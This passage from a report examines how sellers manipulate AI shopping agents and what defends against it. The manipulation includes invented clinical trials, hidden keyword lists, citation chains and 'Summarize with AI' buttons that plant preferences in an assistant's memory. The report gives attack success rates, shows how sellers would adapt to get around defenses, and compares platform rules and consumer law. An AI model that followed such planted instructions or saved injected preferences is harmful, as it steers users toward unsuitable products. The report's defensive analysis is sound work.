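The agent can also group pages that share an origin and count each group once. It might group pages that have the same owner, contain nearly the same text or cite the same source. The review and forum post that both cite a forged authority would then add no weight to that authority's claim.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chain of citations succeeded more than twice as often as a forged authority alone. If a defense grouped the chain's sources perfectly and the agent then treated them like the single forged authority, the chain would succeed less than half as often. Chen and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but did not test them.

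Asking a model to do this informally achieves less. In SafeGEO, telling the model to compare claims across all sources lowered the unsuitable product's success by only 3 to 12 points. With Gemma, the same instruction made the false checklist slightly more effective.

The agent also needs to know which pages are connected, which is hard to tell when one seller can pose as many publishers. Grouping pages too aggressively can discard independent evidence, since two honest reviewers may cite the same genuine trial after testing the cream themselves. The agent should count the trial once but keep both reviewers' own results.

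### Shuffling the order and averaging

In ACES, telling a model to ignore a product's position barely reduced the effect of position on its choices, and some of that effect remained even when the prompt also told the model to prioritize price. Allouah and colleagues conclude that a fix probably requires a change in design. One such change is to run the comparison several times with the products in different random orders and take the most common choice.

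Suppose an agent picks the better of two cameras 80% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. If the shop always lists the better camera second, the agent usually picks the worse one. If the order is randomized for each run, the agent picks the better camera 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent runs would raise that to about 73%, but the user would pay for nine comparisons instead of one.

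Shuffling doesn't counter persuasive content, which stays the same in every order, and a vote amplifies any mistake that most of the runs make. The agent should therefore check the claims before averaging. Using different models for the nine runs would help less than it seems, because their errors are correlated.

### Asking the user

When a user states preferences, the agent can rely on those instead of a seller's suggestions. In both ACES and ABxLab, a stated preference could greatly weaken the effect of endorsements. The agent should ask about preferences before it reads any listings, or the listings may influence its questions. For instance, a page that cites an invented trial of a cream could lead the agent to ask whether the user wants a clinically tested product.

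Stated requirements don't help when a seller lies about meeting them. In SafeGEO, where the requests included specific requirements, Gemma's first choice failed to meet at least one of them in 16.9% of cases with truthful pages and 75.6% with misleading pages. Asking the user questions also takes time, and many people don't know what they want in an office chair until they have seen a few. Two or three questions about budget and firm requirements seem a reasonable compromise.

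The agent can also ask the user to confirm before it buys. The user sees the product, the price and the reasons for the choice, and can stop a purchase that is too expensive or clearly unsuitable. But a user who sees only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice an invented trial. The model that wrote the summary isn't a good judge of it either. On consumer technology questions where the attack had succeeded, models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that didn't know about the attack gave the same answers 0.30 and answers from failed attacks 0.75, so a second model might be able to flag some bad recommendations before the user sees them.

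People also stop reading approval requests that appear too often. Narisetty and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue and add that an attacker can try to deceive the person who approves. It may be better to ask only about purchases that are expensive or depend on an unconfirmed claim, and to show that claim next to the approval button.

Software can check some actions without asking the user. Wu, Hong and colleagues built a module called SUPERVISOR that checks, before a browser agent acts, whether the page contradicts facts the agent already has and whether the action goes beyond what the user requested. For example, it can block an agent from entering an ID number for a job application that doesn't require one. Without the module, attacks succeeded in 67.5% of tests on five agents running on GPT-4o. SUPERVISOR cut that rate by 78.1%, to roughly 15%. On ordinary tasks, the completion rate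 fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and the tasks took 7.7% longer.

That is a good result with a modest downside, but it applies to unsafe actions. If the user asks for a face cream, any cream in the shop fits the request. The module could stop the agent from spending too much or giving away personal data, but it would have no basis for rejecting the agent's choice of cream.

### One listing, step by step

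Suppose a user wants a fragrance-free cream for oily skin. One seller's page cites a clinical trial that never took place. It also shows a true rating of 4.6 stars from 900 buyers, and it contains a hidden list of keywords that includes "fragrance-free". The cream contains perfume. The table shows what each defense would do with the three pieces of content:

| Defense | Invented trial | True rating | Hidden keywords |
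|---|---|---|---|
| Search for commands | Misses it | Leaves it alone | Misses them |
| Compare visible and extracted text | Misses it | Leaves it alone | Removes them |
| Extract attributes | Drops it, unless a field covers clinical evidence | Keeps it | May record the cream as fragrance-free |
| Rewrite in neutral language | Restates it more calmly | Keeps it | May turn them into ordinary prose |
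| Check claims at the source | Finds no record of it | Confirms it with the shop | Finds perfume in the ingredients |
| Group pages by origin | Ignores blogs that merely repeat it | Leaves it alone | Misses them |
| Shuffle and average | Has no effect | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| Ask for preferences first | May give it less weight | May change its weight | May make them more persuasive |
| Ask for confirmation | Helps if the agent labels it unconfirmed | Lets the user see it | Helps if the user sees the ingredients |

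The order of the steps matters. If the software extracts attributes before it compares the visible and hidden text, "fragrance-free" ends up in the same table as the true claims, and the later steps can't trace its source. If the seller puts the same words in visible type, the comparison won't detect the false claim, and only the ingredients list shows that it is false.

The agent should reject this cream because it contains perfume. If it were fragrance-free, it might still be a good choice even if the agent ignored the trial, since 900 buyers gave it a high rating. A defense that discarded the whole page would lose that rating, unless the agent also got it from the shop.

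### How sellers would adapt

Once sellers know which signals an agent relies on, they will try to produce those signals. If agents ignore superlatives, sellers can write calm prose, as the automated attacker did in the shopping test by Bagga and colleagues. If agents read only a table, sellers can exaggerate the values in it. If agents look for a registered trial, sellers can register one too small to show anything. If agents group websites by owner, sellers can pay bloggers who have no other connection to them.

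The results above are probably close to a best case. Wen and colleagues tested all five instructions on the same misleading pages and did not redesign the pages to get around each defense. Wu, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that SUPERVISOR's performance against attackers who adapt is an open question.

The experiment by Bi and colleagues gives some idea of what attackers could gain by adapting. Agents that had received the warning checked about 17% of the time at all three levels of fabricated support. But the share of runs in which they recommended the invented brands rose from 28.6% when the planted pages only asserted the claim to 38.6% when the pages added ratings, certifications and reports.

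Designers can have agents rely on signals that cost more to fake than a seller would gain. Suppose a shop accepts reviews only from buyers, and each fake purchase costs a seller $4 in fees and shipping. Faking 900 reviews would cost $3,600, so a seller would lose money if the higher rating brought in only $2,000 of extra profit. But faking them becomes worthwhile if agents start sending that seller most of their customers. The more weight agents put on a signal, the more expensive it has to be to fake. Penalties can make faking more expensive, but only when someone detects it.

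## Platform rules and law on optimizing for AI systems

Most of the penalties sellers risk today come from search companies, which can lower a page's rank or remove it without going to court. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining GEO* that the companies that run the engines set the rules unilaterally. Consumer law also limits what sellers may claim, but legislators wrote it with human readers in mind.

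### Google's rules

Until May 2026, Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking content highly. A comparison by Search Engine Land shows that Google then added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. Google dated the change May 15 and called it a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates*. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change explicitly applied the existing rules to AI answers and created no new ones.

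Those rules mostly concern how a site makes or places its content. Google prohibits text that a site hides from visitors solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background. It allows text inside tabs that open on a click and text meant for screen readers. It also prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or software write them.

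Google allows sites to buy links only if they mark them so that they don't pass on ranking credit, but a planted phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" doesn't need a link. In its guide for site owners, Google says that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land lists this statement among Google's spam policies, but Google presents it as advice. Google could still penalize such mentions, because it reserves the right to act against practices it hasn't listed.

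The policies put less emphasis on whether content is true. Google treats intentionally false information about a business or service as fraud, and in July 2026 it added a guideline on fake reviews and undisclosed incentives. A single, calmly worded page about an invented clinical trial does not break the rules on hidden text, links or mass-produced content.

Google also penalizes established sites for hosting outside pages that use the site's reputation to rank higher, such as an advertiser's page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. The rule exempts forums, but a separate policy covers spam that users post there. Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* reports that Google has extended its advice on user spam to tools that let people publish shared pages.

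In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating Google's reputation rule under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. In August 2026, Google stopped applying manual penalties under this rule to results shown in the European Economic Area, but it may rank the borrowed section separately from the rest of the site.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2024, Microsoft warned that a site attempting prompt injection against Bing's language models could lose its rank or disappear from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024).

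Bing rewrote its guidelines in February 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the section on keyword stuffing now also covers "Artificially Engineered Language", including content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. In the same guidelines, Bing recognizes generative engine optimization (GEO) as legitimate and advises sites to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put essential information near the top. A seller who follows this advice is also trying to get cited, so the boundary between good structure and engineered language is unclear.

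Microsoft's *Optimizing Your Content for Inclusion in AI Search Answers* explains that assistants break pages into small pieces and tells businesses how to structure their pages accordingly. But Google says that sites don't need to divide their content this way or write differently for AI.

OpenAI's public position is less specific. It told the columnist Christopher Mims, in the article carried by Mint, that it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence. A hot tub maker can't tell from this whether praise on ten friendly websites would count as either. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT, it promised to label ads and keep them from influencing answers. That promise applies only to ads bought from OpenAI, so it doesn't cover a seller's payments to a blogger.

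### What the GEO trade sells

Much of the AI optimization industry sells measurement. Rijo describes how companies such as Profound, Peec AI and Semrush ask AI services fixed sets of questions and record which brands appear in the answers. HubSpot introduced a tool for this in April 2026 at $50 a month. Peec AI found that ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of its searches, which gives companies a reason to publish pages with that word in the title.

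Search Engine Journal's *Prediction* reports that several other companies openly sell mentions and places in "best" lists, and usually say nothing about disclosure. In China, the television test that promoted the invented Apollo-9 tracker used a program sold openly on a shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

Such services can't always change how AI systems describe a client. One of First Page Sage's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, but major news outlets had already reported the client's origins. First Page Sage's chief executive told Mims that the firm couldn't fight against that coverage.

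Estimates of the size of China's GEO market are too far apart to be useful. The research firm iiMedia put it at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), by the research firm Analysys (易观分析), gives a figure of 250 million yuan, about 140 times smaller. The two firms probably count different things as GEO.

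### Buttons that load a preference

Some companies try to influence an assistant through the user's own account. Many assistants let a web link open a chat with a request already filled in, and many also remember a user's preferences. A company can combine these features in a "Summarize with AI" button. The user gets a summary, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may treat the company's request as the user's preference weeks later.

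Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) identified 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies over 60 days. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says that the effects varied by assistant and that some techniques had stopped working.

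These buttons rely on a command, so they are a form of prompt injection, although some also load ordinary sales copy into the assistant's memory. Someone who clicks for a summary hasn't agreed to change the assistant's future advice, though a company could argue that the user chose to click and can see the request in the chat. Google offers a more open version, in which the reader knows what the click is for. Publishers can add a button that invites readers to choose their site as a "preferred source", a setting that Google began extending to its AI answers in May 2026.

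### US and EU consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision. An invented clinical trial on a public product page clearly meets this test, even if the seller wrote the page mainly for AI agents, because shoppers can read it too.

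The FTC's 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials prohibits reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-generated reviews. It also prohibits companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The rule would plainly cover invented customers like those who praised the Apollo-9. It applies less clearly when a firm's clients praise one another, since each client controls only its own site. However, the FTC's endorsement guides call for disclosing connections that readers wouldn't expect, and an exchange of praise could be one.

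The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also prohibits misleading claims and omissions. It lists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, including commissioning false consumer reviews and paying for editorial content without making the payment clear.

These laws apply less clearly when only a machine reads the claim. Suppose hidden text falsely describes a cream as fragrance-free, and an agent buys it for a user who never sees the claim but is harmed by the cream. A European regulator could argue that the claim reached the buyer through the agent. The FTC could instead use its power over unfair practices, which depends on substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid rather than on what they believed. Both arguments seem reasonable but are untested.

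Both legal systems tolerate exaggeration that people don't take literally, such as "the best camera on Earth", but agents may take it more seriously. The head of First Page Sage told Mims that chatbots look for superlatives to put together a narrative. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the boast by its effect on a reasonable person or on the agent that person relied on.

| Practice | Google's or Microsoft's rules | US and EU consumer law |
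|---|---|---|
| Inventing a clinical trial | Google's fraud policy may apply | Plainly prohibits it |
| Inventing customer reviews | Google has a guideline against it | Plainly prohibits it |
| Hiding false product claims | Google prohibits it | Untested if only an agent reads them |
| Paying for a mention without disclosure | Google clearly prohibits it only with an unmarked link | Prohibits it if readers would think the mention independent |
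| Loading a preference through a summary button | Microsoft treats it as an attack | Untested |
| Rewording a page without changing its facts | Both generally allow it | Allows it if the page isn't misleading |

These laws protect consumers, so they offer an employer little help against an applicant who hides invented skills in a résumé.

### China's response to paid planting

Chinese authorities have responded more directly to paid planting. The Apollo-9 test was part of an annual consumer-rights broadcast on March 15, 2026. CGTN (2026) reported that some GEO providers had influenced AI recommendations by publishing large numbers of promotional articles. Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that regulators and experts then warned of "AI data poisoning".

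GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, written by advertising lawyers, treats the broadcast as a policy signal, which is weaker than a fine or a court ruling. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026), the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu are working on standards and enforcement.

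On June 3, China's market regulator issued guidance on advertisements that cite surveys, statistics and other outside material. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) explains how the guidance limits claims to be "best" or "No. 1" in sales. Chinese advertising law generally prohibits such absolute terms but allows some exceptions. Under the guidance, an advertiser can't use an exception if the claim covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than the official industry classifications. A seller therefore couldn't invent a category such as cameras for photographing reptiles through glass and advertise its camera as the best-selling one. The guidance applies whether or not a person or an agent believes the claim, but it would cover a blog post only if the post counted as an advertisement.

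Ge (2026) argues in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* that existing Chinese rules on false promotion, advertising labels and unfair competition can together regulate GEO. This is a legal scholar's interpretation, and courts may not accept all of it.

### Where to draw the line

Broad rules help a platform respond to new tricks, but they leave honest publishers unsure which methods are safe. *Prediction*, written by a consultant who helps websites recover from Google penalties, describes sites that only experimented with questionable tactics but suffered almost as much as pure spam sites. Some companies didn't know that their agencies were breaking the rules. Google issued four spam updates in 2026, up from one in 2025, and didn't disclose what the March update targeted.

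Consumer advocates have more reason to care about false claims and hidden payments than about how a page gained its rank. The Chinese broadcast focused on false claims, showing how AI systems turn fabricated praise into advice. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) applies the same concern to financial decisions, where a planted claim could cost someone far more than the price of a poor fitness tracker.

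Google's rule on mass-produced pages depends on the pages' primary purpose, which is hard to prove because nearly every commercial page is meant to attract attention. Martinez's four tests concern truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and hidden instructions. Ge's criteria are truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Proportionality might rule out posting the same true claim on 40 websites, even though each post could pass all four of Martinez's tests.

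Two common kinds of page are harder to judge. In one, a seller compares its camera with two rivals on price, weight and battery life, where the camera does better, but leaves out autofocus, where it does worse. In the other, a company publishes a list of the "best" cameras and ranks its own first.

| Test | Selective comparison | Self-published "best" list |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Every statement passes | Passes as an opinion, but fails if the company invented the testing |
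| Preserved meaning | Fails if a rewrite dropped the autofocus result | Doesn't apply to a new page |
| Disclosure | Passes if the seller is clearly named | Fails if the list poses as independent |
| No hidden instructions | Passes | Passes |

A new comparison page can pass every test that applies and still mislead. Wen and colleagues found that leaving out a flaw can sway an agent. EU law on comparative advertising addresses such omissions more directly by requiring the compared features to be material, relevant, verifiable and representative. If a camera seller compares three features but omits autofocus, and autofocus matters greatly to buyers, the three may not be representative. A seller shouldn't have to advertise every weakness, but it shouldn't call a selective comparison complete.

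The "best" list is acceptable if the company says it sells the first product and explains how it ranked the products. If it presents the list as an independent review, the FTC's rule on company-controlled review sites probably applies. Google's position is less clear. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*, a Google vice president advised brands against generic "Top 10" posts in an October 2026 article, but neither that article nor Google's guide mentions lists in which companies rank themselves first.

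These lists may already be losing their value. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of AI answers that used such pages left out the brand that ranked itself first. A company's list can therefore become a source for an answer that recommends its rivals. The drop in citations is consistent with a deliberate change by Google, but it doesn't prove one.

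Even an honest label on the list protects the user only if the agent passes it on.
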